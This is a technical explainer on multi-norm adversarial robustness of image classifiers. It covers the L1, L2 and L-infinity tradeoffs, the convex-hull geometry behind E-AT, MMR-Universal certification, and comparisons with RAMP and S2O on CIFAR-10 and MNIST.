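Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiments show a conflict between L1 and L-infinity robustness. The table alone cannot show it, because training in either norm raises accuracy in the other above the undefended network's 0.0%. They took a much larger L-infinity-trained network from other researchers, which scored 65.6%, 66.9% and 8.1% against L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and trained it for three more epochs on L1 attacks. It then scored 33.9%, 74.7% and 70.2%, having lost nearly half of its L-infinity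 robustness. They also started from an L1-trained ResNet-18 with 22.0%, 64.8% and 60.3%, and three epochs of L-infinity training changed this to 44.2%, 66.6% and 25.4%. Both times, accuracy rose in the new norm and fell sharply in the old one. L2 accuracy also rose both times, even though neither run used an L2 attack.

These swings exaggerate the conflict, however, because they occur when training drops a norm. They don't show how robust a network can be to that norm when training includes it.

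### What joint training costs

Worst-of-three training is a fairer test of whether one network can be robust in all three norms. Compared with the specialist in each norm, the network trained this way ("max") loses 2.4 points in L-infinity (48.1 to 45.7), 2.7 points in L2 (68.7 to 66.0) and 10.9 points in L1 (59.5 to 48.6). Its clean accuracy is also lower, at 80.4% against 84.0% to 88.9% for the specialists. One network can therefore be fairly robust in all three norms at these budgets, and the near-total failure of L-infinity training against L1 is due more to what that training leaves out than to a limit on what is possible.

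Croce and Hein repeated the comparison with a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, and the "max" network lost 3.6, 5.6 and 11.4 points against the specialists. These losses are somewhat larger than the smaller network's, and the largest is again in L1. On this evidence, more capacity doesn't reduce the tradeoff, but the evidence is limited to two network sizes trained with different schedules.

The trade-off between L-infinity and L2 robustness is small here, but Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) write in *Generalist++* that training for robustness to L-infinity attacks typically compromises robustness to L2 attacks. To address this, they train a separate copy of the network for each norm and merge the copies' weights at intervals.

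Most of the loss is in L1, partly because of how "max" picks its attacks. It trains on whichever of the three does the most damage to an image, and in Croce and Hein's runs that was the L-infinity attack three to four times as often as the L1 attack. The L-infinity budget of 8/255 is the hardest of the three to defend against, with a best accuracy of 48.1%, compared with 59.5% for L1 and 68.7% for L2. Based on volume, one would have expected L1 to be the easiest. SAT instead gives each norm an equal share of the training, and it loses 7.4 points in L-infinity, 5.5 in L1 and only 0.7 in L2. How the loss divides between L1 and L-infinity therefore depends largely on the training method, and under "max" the budgets determine the split.

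The budgets also affect which method ranks first. In all five rows of joint training, the union accuracy is at most 1.7 points below the L-infinity accuracy. Almost every image that survives the L-infinity attack also survives the other two, so at these budgets the union accuracy mostly measures L-infinity robustness. "Max" and multi steepest descent have the highest union accuracy, at 44.0% and 43.9%, because they preserve the most L-infinity robustness. SAT and E-AT have the highest average accuracy across the three norms, at 54.2%, while "max" and multi steepest descent come last.

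The gaps between methods are also smaller than the effect of a better attack. Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for their original multi steepest descent network. When Croce and Hein attacked the same network with APGD, they measured 41.4%. This 5.6-point drop is larger than the 3.9-point gap between the best and worst of the five joint methods in the table.

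## What L1 and L-infinity robustness together imply for L2

E-AT trains without L2 attacks, yet its network did slightly better against them than the "max" network, which trains on them. Croce and Hein based E-AT on a geometric result from their 2019 paper. For a linear classifier, robustness in L1 and L-infinity at the standard CIFAR-10 budgets guarantees robustness to every L2 perturbation up to about 0.61, but for an arbitrary classifier the guarantee extends only to about 0.22. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 falls between the two, so whether L1 and L-infinity robustness is enough for L2 depends on how closely a network behaves like a linear classifier.

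### The largest L2 ball inside the union

Suppose we know only that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in an L-infinity ball and an L1 ball centered on an image. The guaranteed L2 radius is then that of the largest L2 ball centered on the image that fits inside the union of the two.

A simple lower limit on the robust L2 radius is the radius of the larger of the two L2 balls that fit inside the L1 and L∞ balls. On CIFAR-10, the larger one is inside the L1 ball and has radius 0.2165. But a perturbation outside the union must be outside both balls, so its largest coordinate must exceed ε∞ and its absolute changes must sum to more than ε1. Its L2 norm is smallest when one coordinate changes by ε∞ and the remaining ε1 − ε∞ is spread evenly over the other d − 1 coordinates, because a fixed total has the smallest sum of squares when all the parts are equal.

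Proposition 3.1 in the 2019 paper by Croce and Hein gives the resulting radius for any p between 1 and infinity, provided that neither ball contains the other:

radius in the union = (ε∞^p + (ε1 − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p − 1))^(1/p)

At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets and p = 2, this is

√(0.0314² + 11.97²/3,071) = 0.218

The corresponding perturbation changes one colour value by eight grey levels and each of the other 3,071 by just under one level. Using both balls together has barely improved on the 0.2165 from the L1 ball alone. (The 2022 paper prints 0.2188, which comes from a simplified formula that slightly overestimates the radius.)

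No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. For example, a classifier could change its answer only if the first colour value rises by more than 8/255 and the sum of all the values rises by more than 12. No perturbation in the L-infinity ball meets the first condition, and none in the L1 ball meets the second, so the classifier is robust in both. Yet some perturbation with an L2 norm only slightly above 0.218 meets both conditions and changes the answer.

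### Why a linear classifier is safe on the convex hull

A linear classifier can't combine two conditions in this way. Its output at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its outputs at those points, so if the output is positive at all of them, it is positive at the average. The convex hull of the two balls consists of all weighted averages of their points, so a linear classifier that is safe on both balls is safe on the whole hull.

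Four coordinates are enough to see the difference. Let ε∞ = 0.2 and ε1 = 0.5, and average four perturbations with these weights:

- 2/9 of (0.5, 0, 0, 0), a corner of the L1 ball
- 2/9 of (0, 0.5, 0, 0), another corner of the L1 ball
- 5/18 of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), a corner of the L-infinity ball
- 5/18 of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.2), another corner of the L-infinity ball

The result is (2/9, 2/9, 1/9, 0). Its largest coordinate is 0.22 and its L1 norm is 0.56, so it lies outside both balls, but any linear classifier that is robust in both balls is also robust to this perturbation. Its L2 norm is 1/3. The largest L2 ball inside the union has a radius of 0.265, the L2 norm of (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

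Croce and Hein make the same argument with half-spaces. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, and the convex hull of a set is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it. If both balls lie on the same side of the boundary, so does their convex hull. The argument also covers linear classifiers with ten classes, because the region assigned to each class is an intersection of nine half-spaces and therefore convex. More generally, the argument holds for any classifier if the set of inputs that receive the correct answer is convex around the image.

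### How far the hull reaches

Theorem 3.1 gives the radius of the largest Lp ball inside the hull:

radius in the hull = ε1 / (ε1/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q)

Here α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q = 2 when p = 2. The formula is exact, not just a lower bound.

This proof sketch for L2 starts from the flat faces of the hull. Each face lies on the decision boundary of a linear classifier that only just passes both tests. If we scale the classifier's weights so that its margin is 1, the distance to the boundary in each norm is 1 divided by the dual norm of the weights. Passing the L1 test therefore means that no weight exceeds 1/ε1 in absolute value, and passing the L-infinity test means that the absolute weights add up to at most 1/ε∞. The L2 distance is 1 divided by the L2 norm of the weights.

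The face closest to the centre therefore belongs to the classifier with the largest L2 norm that these two limits allow. Concentrating the weights raises their L2 norm, so this classifier gives the maximum weight, 1/ε1, to as many coordinates as the limit on the sum permits. That number, k, is the whole part of ε1/ε∞. The rest of the sum, α/ε1, goes to one more coordinate. The L2 norm of the weights is then √(k + α²)/ε1, and inverting it gives the formula. Croce and Hein derive the same weights with a longer argument that works out which corners of the two balls can lie on the same face.

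In the example with four coordinates, these weights are (2, 2, 1, 0). The largest is 2 = 1/0.5, the sum is 5 = 1/0.2, and the L2 norm is 3, which gives an L2 radius of 1/3.

On CIFAR-10, ε1/ε∞ is 382.5. The least favourable classifier puts its maximum weight on 382 coordinates and half of that on one more, and the radius is

12/√(382 + 0.25) = 0.614

The 2022 paper prints 0.6178, which seems to be a misprint because the formula beside it gives 0.6138. The difference has no practical consequence, since both values are well above 0.5.

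Unlike the hull formula, the union formula depends on the number of dimensions. If the same budgets of 8/255 and 12 applied to a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the union radius would fall to 0.044 while the hull radius stayed at 0.614. Croce and Hein also show that the hull's advantage is greatest when ε1/ε∞ = √d. At that ratio, the hull radius is about 3.8 times the union radius for MNIST (d = 784) and 5.3 times for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072). The standard CIFAR-10 budgets have a ratio far above √d ≈ 55, and their hull radius is 2.8 times the union radius.

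### The geometric-mean rule

If ε1/ε∞ is a whole number, α is zero and the L2 radius of the hull is exactly

√(ε1 × ε∞)

This radius is the geometric mean of the L1 and L-infinity budgets when their ratio is a whole number, and very slightly larger otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the geometric mean is 0.6136 and the exact radius is 0.6138.

Changing only 382 colour values by 8/255 each uses the full L-infinity budget and, with an L1 norm of 11.98, nearly all of the L1 budget. The L2 norm of this perturbation is √382 × 8/255, or 0.613. In general, a change of ε∞ in ε1/ε∞ coordinates uses up both budgets. Its squares add up to (ε1/ε∞) × ε∞² = ε1 × ε∞, so its L2 norm is √(ε1 × ε∞). No perturbation within both budgets has a larger L2 norm, so the L2 ball with this radius contains the intersection of the L1 and L-infinity balls. It also fits inside their convex hull.

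The rule also has a short algebraic proof. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, write out the distance to a linear decision boundary, the margin divided by the dual norm, for all three norms. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so it follows that

L2 distance ≥ √(L1 distance × L-infinity distance)

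In this form the rule uses the actual distances for one image, not the budgets. Suppose a linear classifier's answer on some image doesn't change under any L1 perturbation below 20, but is only safe against L-infinity perturbations below 5/255. The image fails the standard L-infinity test at 8/255, but its L2 distance is at least √(20 × 5/255) ≈ 0.63, so it passes the L2 test at 0.5. A large distance in one norm can make up for a small one in the other, which may help explain why the L1-trained network in the previous section did so much better in L2 than in L-infinity.

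For other Lp norms between L1 and L-infinity, the hull radius is close to ε∞ × (ε1/ε∞)^(1/p), which is about 0.14 for L4 at the standard budgets.

### Using the rule to choose budgets

Croce and Hein (2019) used the rule to set L1 budgets. They chose L-infinity and L2 budgets consistent with earlier work, then set ε1 so that the geometric mean √(ε1 × ε∞) was slightly above ε2. The table lists their choices for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), a German traffic sign dataset and CIFAR-10. The last column is ε2²/ε∞, the smallest L1 budget for which the geometric mean reaches ε2.

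| Dataset | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L2 radius of the hull | Smallest L1 budget under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.9 |
| German traffic signs | 4/255 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.217 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.125 | 1.28 |

Each L1 budget is the smallest permitted value rounded up to the next whole number, although the paper doesn't mention rounding. Unlike most of the budgets in the first section, these have a stated reason, which is that a linear classifier that passes the L1 and L-infinity tests at these budgets must also pass the L2 test. The reason doesn't involve how visible an L1 perturbation is or how likely anyone is to attempt one. The union alone wouldn't ensure that the classifier passes the L2 test, because it guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.105 on MNIST and 0.037 on CIFAR-10, about a third of the L2 budget in both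 cases.

At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, the same rule would require an L1 budget of at least 7.97. The usual L1 budget of 12 is about 50% larger, so L2 is redundant for a linear classifier there too. On MNIST, the usual budgets are 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. The rule covers L2 budgets only up to √(0.3 × 10) ≈ 1.73, which is less than 2, so a defense that relies on it should do worse in L2.

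### Certifying all three norms with MMR-Universal

Many image classifiers are piecewise linear. A ReLU unit, the most common building block, outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. In the region around a given image where no unit switches between these two states, the network's output is a linear function of the image (plus a constant). This region is convex with flat sides because each unit's switching boundary is flat there.

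If the L1 and L-infinity balls both fit inside that region, so does their hull. The network is then linear everywhere on the hull, and the hull theorem applies exactly. Croce and Hein used this result to build a training method called MMR-Universal, where MMR stands for maximum margin regularizer. The regularizer is an extra term in the training loss that rewards distance from two kinds of flat boundary, the sides of the linear region and the decision boundaries where another class would overtake the correct one.

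For each of these boundaries, the method computes the L1 and L-infinity distances from the training image and adds the penalty

λ1 × max(0, 1 − L1 distance/γ1) + λ∞ × max(0, 1 − L-infinity distance/γ∞)

The values γ1 and γ∞ are target distances, and λ1 and λ∞ set the strength of each part. The penalty disappears once a boundary is farther than both targets. If the network misclassifies the image, the distance to the decision boundary counts as negative, which makes the penalty larger. The method averages the penalties over all the decision boundaries and, separately, over the nearest sides of the region. It uses many sides because pushing them all away enlarges the region faster than pushing only the nearest one. The number of sides starts at 20% of the number of hidden units and falls to 5% during training.

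No L2 distance appears anywhere. The best targets were usually between one and two times the test budgets. In the MNIST example that Croce and Hein publish with their code, the targets are 0.15 in L-infinity and 1 in L1, compared with test budgets of 0.1 and 1.

They tested the method on small networks with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 hidden units, using the first 1,000 test images. The certified union error is the share of images for which, in at least one of the three balls, existing verification methods could not rule out a harmful perturbation. The attack error is the share for which an attack found one, and the true union error lies between the two. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the best result among the ten other training methods they compared, including ordinary training.

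| Dataset | Clean error | Attack error, union | Certified union error | Best certified union error of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0 | 12.4 | 20.8 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.6 | 43.5 | 52.9 | 86.8 |
| German traffic signs | 16.0 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 98.0 |

The method certifies 79.2% of MNIST images and 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images against all three perturbation types at once, while most of the other methods certify none or almost none.

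The results for each norm support the geometric argument. On CIFAR-10, the certified error is 53.6% in L2, compared with 63.8% in L-infinity and 63.4% in L1. L2 also has the lowest certified error on the other three datasets, even though training did not target it. The L2 figures don't depend on the theorem, because the verification method checked the L2 ball directly.

Certified training in a single norm doesn't have this effect. An MNIST network trained to be certifiable in L-infinity had a certified error of 4.4% in that norm and 100% in both of the others, although L2 attacks fooled it on only 2.8% of images. Croce and Hein also combined the margin penalty in one extreme norm with adversarial training in the other. In both versions, the certified error on MNIST was 100% in the norm without the penalty.

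MMR-Universal's certificates come with a higher clean error on CIFAR-10, about twice the 23.3% of an undefended network of the same design. Plain L-infinity adversarial training also withstands actual attacks better, with an attack error of 52.5% in the union compared with 63.8% for MMR-Universal, but nobody can certify its result. The CIFAR-10 budgets are also small, at a quarter, a fifth and a sixth of the standard values in L-infinity, L2 and L1. A larger network brought no significant improvement. In 2022, Croce and Hein described their own approach as limited to small networks and relatively small radii.

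### What changes for ordinary networks

Without such training, the balls can extend over many linear regions, and the hull theorem no longer guarantees anything. For example, a small ReLU network with only two linear pieces can exactly implement the classifier with two conditions from earlier in this section, and its L2 guarantee is 0.218 instead of 0.614. Its error region has a corner that lies inside the hull of the two balls but outside their union.

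Göpfert and colleagues show that the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances to a curved decision boundary need not vary together. They use a two-dimensional classifier whose boundary is a parabola, and place all the data points at an L2 distance of 1 from it. The L2 robustness curve drops in a single step at that distance, while the other two curves drop in several steps because the L1 and L-infinity distances differ from point to point. For a linear classifier, all three curves would have the same shape. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that linear classifiers are not enough to understand robustness in general, because linear classifiers remove the freedom that the choice of norm otherwise provides.

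Limits on pixel values cause another problem, even for linear classifiers. The theorem assumes that a classifier withstands every perturbation in the L1 ball, including those that push a colour value above 1 or below 0, but attacks on images only use perturbations that keep values within that range.

Suppose one colour value is 0.9, so it can rise by only 0.1. A linear classifier computes a score by adding 9.9 times the rise in that value to 1/1,200 of the total rise in all the others, and it changes its prediction when the score exceeds 1. The best valid L1 attack raises the first value by 0.1 and the others by a total of 11.9, which gives a score of 0.9999, just short of the threshold. The best L-infinity attack reaches only 0.39. But raising the first value by 0.1 and every other value by one grey level gives a score slightly above 1, and this perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.24. The classifier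 therefore passes the standard L1 and L-infinity tests on valid images but fails the L2 test at less than half the usual budget.

The example is contrived, since the classifier gives one colour value almost 12,000 times the weight of any other, but it shows that the 0.614 guarantee isn't strictly valid for images, even when the classifier is linear. The MMR-Universal bound doesn't have this problem, because its distances to the boundaries are calculated without the pixel limits.

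Whether trained networks behave enough like linear classifiers for the rule to work is therefore an empirical question. Croce and Hein conjectured that the rule would hold at least approximately.

### E-AT: training on the two extreme norms

E-AT (extreme-norm adversarial training) applies this conjecture. Croce and Hein propose leaving out L2 attacks if the hull radius is larger than the L2 budget. Each batch of training images gets either an L1 attack or an L-infinity attack, so an epoch takes about as long as one of single-norm training. On their hardware, an E-AT epoch took 160 seconds for a ResNet-18, compared with 306 for multi steepest descent and 466 for "max".

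For training from scratch, picking one of the two norms at random with equal probability works well. Fine-tuning a network that is already robust in one norm leaves less time to correct an imbalance, so E-AT chooses the weaker norm more often. The probability of an L1 attack is

L1 error / (L1 error + L-infinity error)

where the errors are running averages of how often recent attacks succeeded. A network that fails on 92% of images under L1 attack and 52% under L-infinity attack, for example, would get an L1 attack in 64% of batches.

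The comparison of fine-tuning methods is a useful check on the geometry because all of them start from the same network. Croce and Hein took an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it for three epochs with each method, repeating every run five times. These are the robust accuracies at the standard budgets, in percent:

| Fine-tuning method | Uses L2 attacks | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
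|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| SAT | Yes | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 |
| "Avg" | Yes | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| "Max" | Yes | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 |
| Multi steepest descent | Yes | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| E-AT | No | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

Leaving out L2 attacks does not seem to reduce L2 robustness. E-AT's 68.1% is higher than three of the four methods that use them and 0.3 points below the fourth. However, a robust starting point matters. Three epochs of E-AT on an undefended network gave a union accuracy of 29.8% and reduced its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6%.

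The same happens with a much larger network. Three epochs of E-AT raised L2 accuracy from 66.9% to 78.2% in the L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 that Croce and Hein also fine-tuned on L1 attacks alone. A network of the same architecture trained on L2 attacks reaches 81.7%. On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT also raised L2 accuracy in every network they tried.

These results are consistent with the hull theorem, but they don't establish that it explains the gain in L2 accuracy. Fine-tuning the same WideResNet on L1 attacks alone brought its L2 accuracy to 74.7%, so most of the gain doesn't require training on both norms.

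The behaviour of "max" during training is closer to what the theorem predicts. For a linear function, an L2 attack with a budget below 0.614 is never the most damaging of the three. Croce and Hein found that the L2 attack was almost never the most damaging one for a training image, and the same was true of the individual L2 steps in multi steepest descent. Both methods therefore do a lot of computation for L2 attacks or steps that they hardly ever use.

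### Varying the budgets with their product fixed

Croce and Hein also tested the geometry directly. They fine-tuned the L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 with E-AT for three epochs at several pairs of L-infinity and L1 budgets, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The product of the two budgets was the same for every pair, so by the hull theorem, L2 robustness should be nearly the same too, while the guarantee from the union varies by a factor of 3.5. The table gives both radii for the ends of the range and for the standard budgets.

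| L-infinity budget | L1 budget | L2 radius in the union | L2 radius in the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 6 | 0.124 | 0.614 |
| 8/255 | 12 | 0.218 | 0.614 |
| 4/255 | 24 | 0.433 | 0.614 |

(The paper gives the range for the union as 0.13 to 0.44, slightly above what its formula yields.)

Croce and Hein measured L2 robustness with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest harmful perturbation for each image and so gives a whole robustness curve. The L2 curves were similar for all the pairs. The networks trained with the smaller L1 budgets were slightly less robust, which Croce and Hein attribute to their lower clean accuracy. From these results they conclude that the theorem for linear classifiers also holds empirically for deep networks.

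The experiment is good evidence that the union radius does not determine L2 robustness. At budgets of 16/255 and 6, the union guarantees only a quarter of the usual L2 budget, yet the network is about as robust as the others. The experiment is weaker evidence for the geometric mean, because every pair of budgets had the same product. If the rule is right, doubling both budgets should roughly double the L2 distances, which this experiment didn't test. The starting network also had 59.8% L2 robust accuracy before any fine-tuning, and three epochs may be too few for different budgets to produce different curves. Training from scratch at each pair, and adding a second set of pairs with a different product, would give stronger evidence.

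The choice of network also limits how far the result generalizes. Croce and Hein motivate the rule by noting that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, but the ResNet-18 models they trained from scratch use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and so have no exactly linear regions. If the rule holds for these models, it is probably because the gradient changes little over distances of this size, which adversarial training may itself encourage. A network with a more strongly curved loss could behave differently, and Croce and Hein ran the varied-budget test only on this small architecture.

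On MNIST, the usual L2 budget of 2 exceeds the hull radius of 1.74, which allows a test that the fixed-product experiment lacks. E-AT should be less robust here in L2 than SAT, which trains on all three norms. Trained from scratch, E-AT reaches 56.4% robust accuracy in L2, against 65.7% for SAT. The two are almost equal in L1, at 61.1% and 61.3%, and E-AT is ahead in L-infinity, at 69.0% against 62.0%. E-AT is therefore clearly behind only in the norm where the rule predicts it, though SAT has the higher union accuracy, 53.9% to 50.6%. E-AT's L2 accuracy varied by about four points between runs, less than half of its 9.3-point gap to SAT.

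Croce and Hein then raised the training budgets to 0.33 in L-infinity and 14 in L1, which brings the hull radius to 2.16. Five epochs of E-AT at these budgets, starting from an L2-trained network, gave 65.9% in L2 and 56.2% in the union, better than SAT. But the starting network already had 70.7% in L2, so this run shows that E-AT can largely preserve L2 robustness at these budgets, not create it. Training from scratch at the larger budgets gave a lower union accuracy than at the usual ones, possibly because the task becomes too hard to learn. The geometry can indicate which budgets would make L2 attacks unnecessary, but a network may not be trainable at those budgets.

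## CIFAR-10 when the budgets are changed

At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, union accuracy is close to L-infinity accuracy, and adding L2 attacks to the L1 and L-infinity attacks lowers it by almost nothing. Neither result holds at every set of budgets. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) trained the same small network with twelve other sets of budgets, and *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reused two of them. Tramèr and Boneh had earlier used smaller budgets and only two norms.

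The last column of the table gives the hull radius, √(ε1 × ε∞).

| Source | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Containment | L2 radius of the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | 4/255 | – | 2000/255 (7.84) | None | 0.351 |
| Maini and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 | None | 0.600 |
| Standard budgets | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | None | 0.614 |
| Jiang and Singh, Jin and colleagues | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | L-infinity inside L2 | 0.307 |
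| Jiang and Singh, Jin and colleagues | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | None | 0.614 |

### Two norms at smaller budgets

Tramèr and Boneh trained the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues for about 205 epochs and tested it on 1,000 images. They ran three L1 attacks and counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all three. Results are given as percentages.

| Training | L-infinity | L1 | Union | Clean images |
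|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 92.0 |
| L1 only | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 | 90.8 |
| "Avg" | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 91.1 |
| "Max" | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 91.2 |

With the changed budgets, training on L1 alone gives three quarters of the L-infinity specialist's robustness to L-infinity perturbations, compared with less than half at the standard budgets (22.1% against 48.1%). Both jointly trained networks are also less robust to L1 than to L-infinity perturbations, whereas the reverse is true at the standard budgets. These results fit the change in budgets, since the L-infinity budget is half its standard value and the L1 budget is about two thirds of its standard value.

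Tramèr and Boneh measure the tradeoff against the best union accuracy that one network could reach if robustness in one norm did not reduce robustness in the other. This is the accuracy of the weaker specialist, 66.2%, assuming that the images vulnerable in one norm are also vulnerable in the other. The "max" network falls 5.1 points short. The same calculation for Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 at the standard budgets gives a best possible union accuracy of 48.1% and a shortfall of 4.1 points. Both networks lose roughly 8% of the best possible union accuracy, although union accuracy is 17 points higher at the smaller budgets.

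Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorise more because they fail to learn features robust to both attacks.

They also tried an attack that mixes the two norms. It scales the L-infinity ball by a fraction β and the L1 ball by 1 − β, then adds one perturbation from each. As β runs from 0 to 1, these sums fill exactly the convex hull of the two balls, so this attack tests the hull argument from the previous section more directly than E-AT does. A linear classifier that withstands both separate attacks would also withstand the mixed one. The "max" network's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%, though some of that drop may come from running another attack. Mixing L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of a network trained on those two attacks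 by almost ten points. Near the test images, then, the L-infinity and L1 network behaves much like a linear classifier, at least at these budgets.

### An L-infinity ball inside the L2 ball

RAMP, Jiang and Singh's training method, focuses on two of the three norms, which they call the key tradeoff pair. It attacks every batch in both norms and trains on the more damaging result for each image. When the network classifies an image correctly under the first attack, an extra loss term pulls its predictions under the second attack toward those under the first. RAMP also mixes in part of the weight updates from ordinary training to protect clean accuracy.

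They say they choose the two balls with the largest volumes. This rule gives the pairs they report for the two changed sets in the table above: L2 and L1 at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, and L2 and L-infinity at an L2 budget of 1.5. It does not give the pair they report at the standard budgets, L-infinity and L1, because the L1 ball has the smallest volume of the three in 3,072 dimensions. Leaving out L2 is still reasonable at those budgets, because the L2 ball lies inside the convex hull of the other two.

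Jin and colleagues' method, S2O, adds a penalty that reduces correlations between the network's weights. They applied it on top of RAMP. Their figures for the other three methods are identical to Jiang and Singh's, so only the S2O rows are new. All the networks below are PreAct ResNet-18s trained from scratch, and the attack is AutoAttack.

| Budgets (L-infinity, L2, L1) | Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Clean images |
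|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | E-AT | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 87.2 |
| | "Max" | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 85.6 |
| | RAMP | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 86.3 |
| | RAMP with S2O | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 87.1 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | E-AT | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 | 83.5 |
| | "Max" | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 | 74.6 |
| | RAMP | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 | 74.4 |
| | RAMP with S2O | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 | 74.9 |

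In the first set of budgets, the L-infinity ball lies entirely inside the L2 ball. A corner of the L-infinity ball at 2/255 has an L2 norm of √3,072 × 2/255 = 0.435, which is less than the L2 budget of 0.5. The union of the three balls is therefore just the union of the L2 and L1 balls. The largest L-infinity budget that fits inside this L2 ball is 2.3/255. Jiang and Singh describe this set simply as a case with a small L-infinity budget.

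For all four methods, the union accuracy equals the L1 accuracy to the last reported decimal, so almost every image that survives the L1 attack also survives the L2 and L-infinity attacks.

A network trained only on L1 attacks might therefore do just as well. Croce and Hein's L1-trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 59.5% in L1 and 64.9% in L2. Since the L-infinity ball of radius 2/255 is inside the L2 ball, the network's L-infinity accuracy should be at least 64.9%. If almost every image that survives the L1 attack survives the L2 attack here too, its union accuracy would be close to 59.5%, level with RAMP's 59.1% and the 59.9% with S2O. At the standard budgets, the same network has a union accuracy of 22.1%. Nobody seems to have run this test, and neither paper includes single-norm networks at the changed budgets. Without those results, it's impossible to tell how much robustness any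 of these methods loses by defending against several norms, or whether any tradeoff remains at 2/255.

### An L2 budget of 1.5

In the second set, the L2 budget of 1.5 is 2.4 times the hull radius of 0.614. For a linear classifier's robustness in L1 and L-infinity to guarantee robustness at this L2 budget, the L1 budget would have to be about 72 instead of 12.

The L2 ball of radius 1.5 contains the L-infinity ball of radius 6.9/255, so a network's true L2 accuracy at 1.5 can't exceed its L-infinity accuracy at 6.9/255. The L-infinity ball used in the evaluation is slightly larger, and its corners, which have an L2 norm of 1.74, lie outside the L2 ball. The L2 budget therefore covers most of the L-infinity budget, and the union accuracy is within 0.1 points of the L2 accuracy for every method.

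E-AT, which trains on no L2 attacks, is ten points behind "max" in L2 accuracy and almost twelve behind RAMP. Jiang and Singh attribute this to the missing L2 examples, and the hull rule predicts a weakness in L2 specifically. The networks trained for the larger L2 budget have higher union accuracy than E-AT, but their accuracy on unperturbed images is about nine points below its 83.5%.

In the first set, E-AT does slightly better in L2 than "max", which trains on L2 attacks, even though the L2 budget of 0.5 is also well above the hull radius of 0.307. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rule, because the hull radius is only a lower limit, calculated as if each image were no safer than the budgets require. For a linear classifier, an image with an L1 distance of 12 is safe in L2 at 0.5 if its L-infinity distance is at least 5.3/255, and many images probably exceed that even when the training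 budget is 2/255.

In both sets, S2O has the highest union accuracy, followed by RAMP, "max" and E-AT. E-AT is 1.0 point behind "max" in the first set but 10.1 points behind in the second. With training from scratch, RAMP leads "max" by 2.7 and 1.5 points, but it led by only 0.1 and 0.3 points when Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a network that was already robust in L-infinity. S2O leads RAMP by 0.8 and 0.4 points, but Jin and colleagues don't report the spread between runs. RAMP's union accuracy had a reported spread of 0.2 to 0.6 points at the standard budgets, so at least the smaller of S2O's gains could be noise.

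### One budget at a time

Jiang and Singh also ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment on budgets. They started from the standard set, changed one budget and kept the other two, using the same architecture, training data and attack. The table gives E-AT's full results and RAMP's union accuracy for comparison, both trained from scratch.

| Changed budget | L2 radius of the hull | E-AT L-infinity | E-AT L2 | E-AT L1 | E-AT union | E-AT clean | RAMP union |
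|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 2/255 | 0.307 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 87.2 | 59.1 |
| L-infinity 4/255 | 0.434 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| L-infinity 12/255 | 0.751 | 28.8 | 64.0 | 50.1 | 28.7 | 77.5 | 33.3 |
| L-infinity 16/255 | 0.868 | 18.8 | 58.7 | 47.7 | 18.7 | 69.4 | 25.0 |
| L2 0.25 | 0.614 | 41.3 | 75.6 | 52.9 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 44.5 |
| L2 0.75 | 0.614 | 41.2 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 83.0 | 44.5 |
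| L2 1.0 | 0.614 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 40.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
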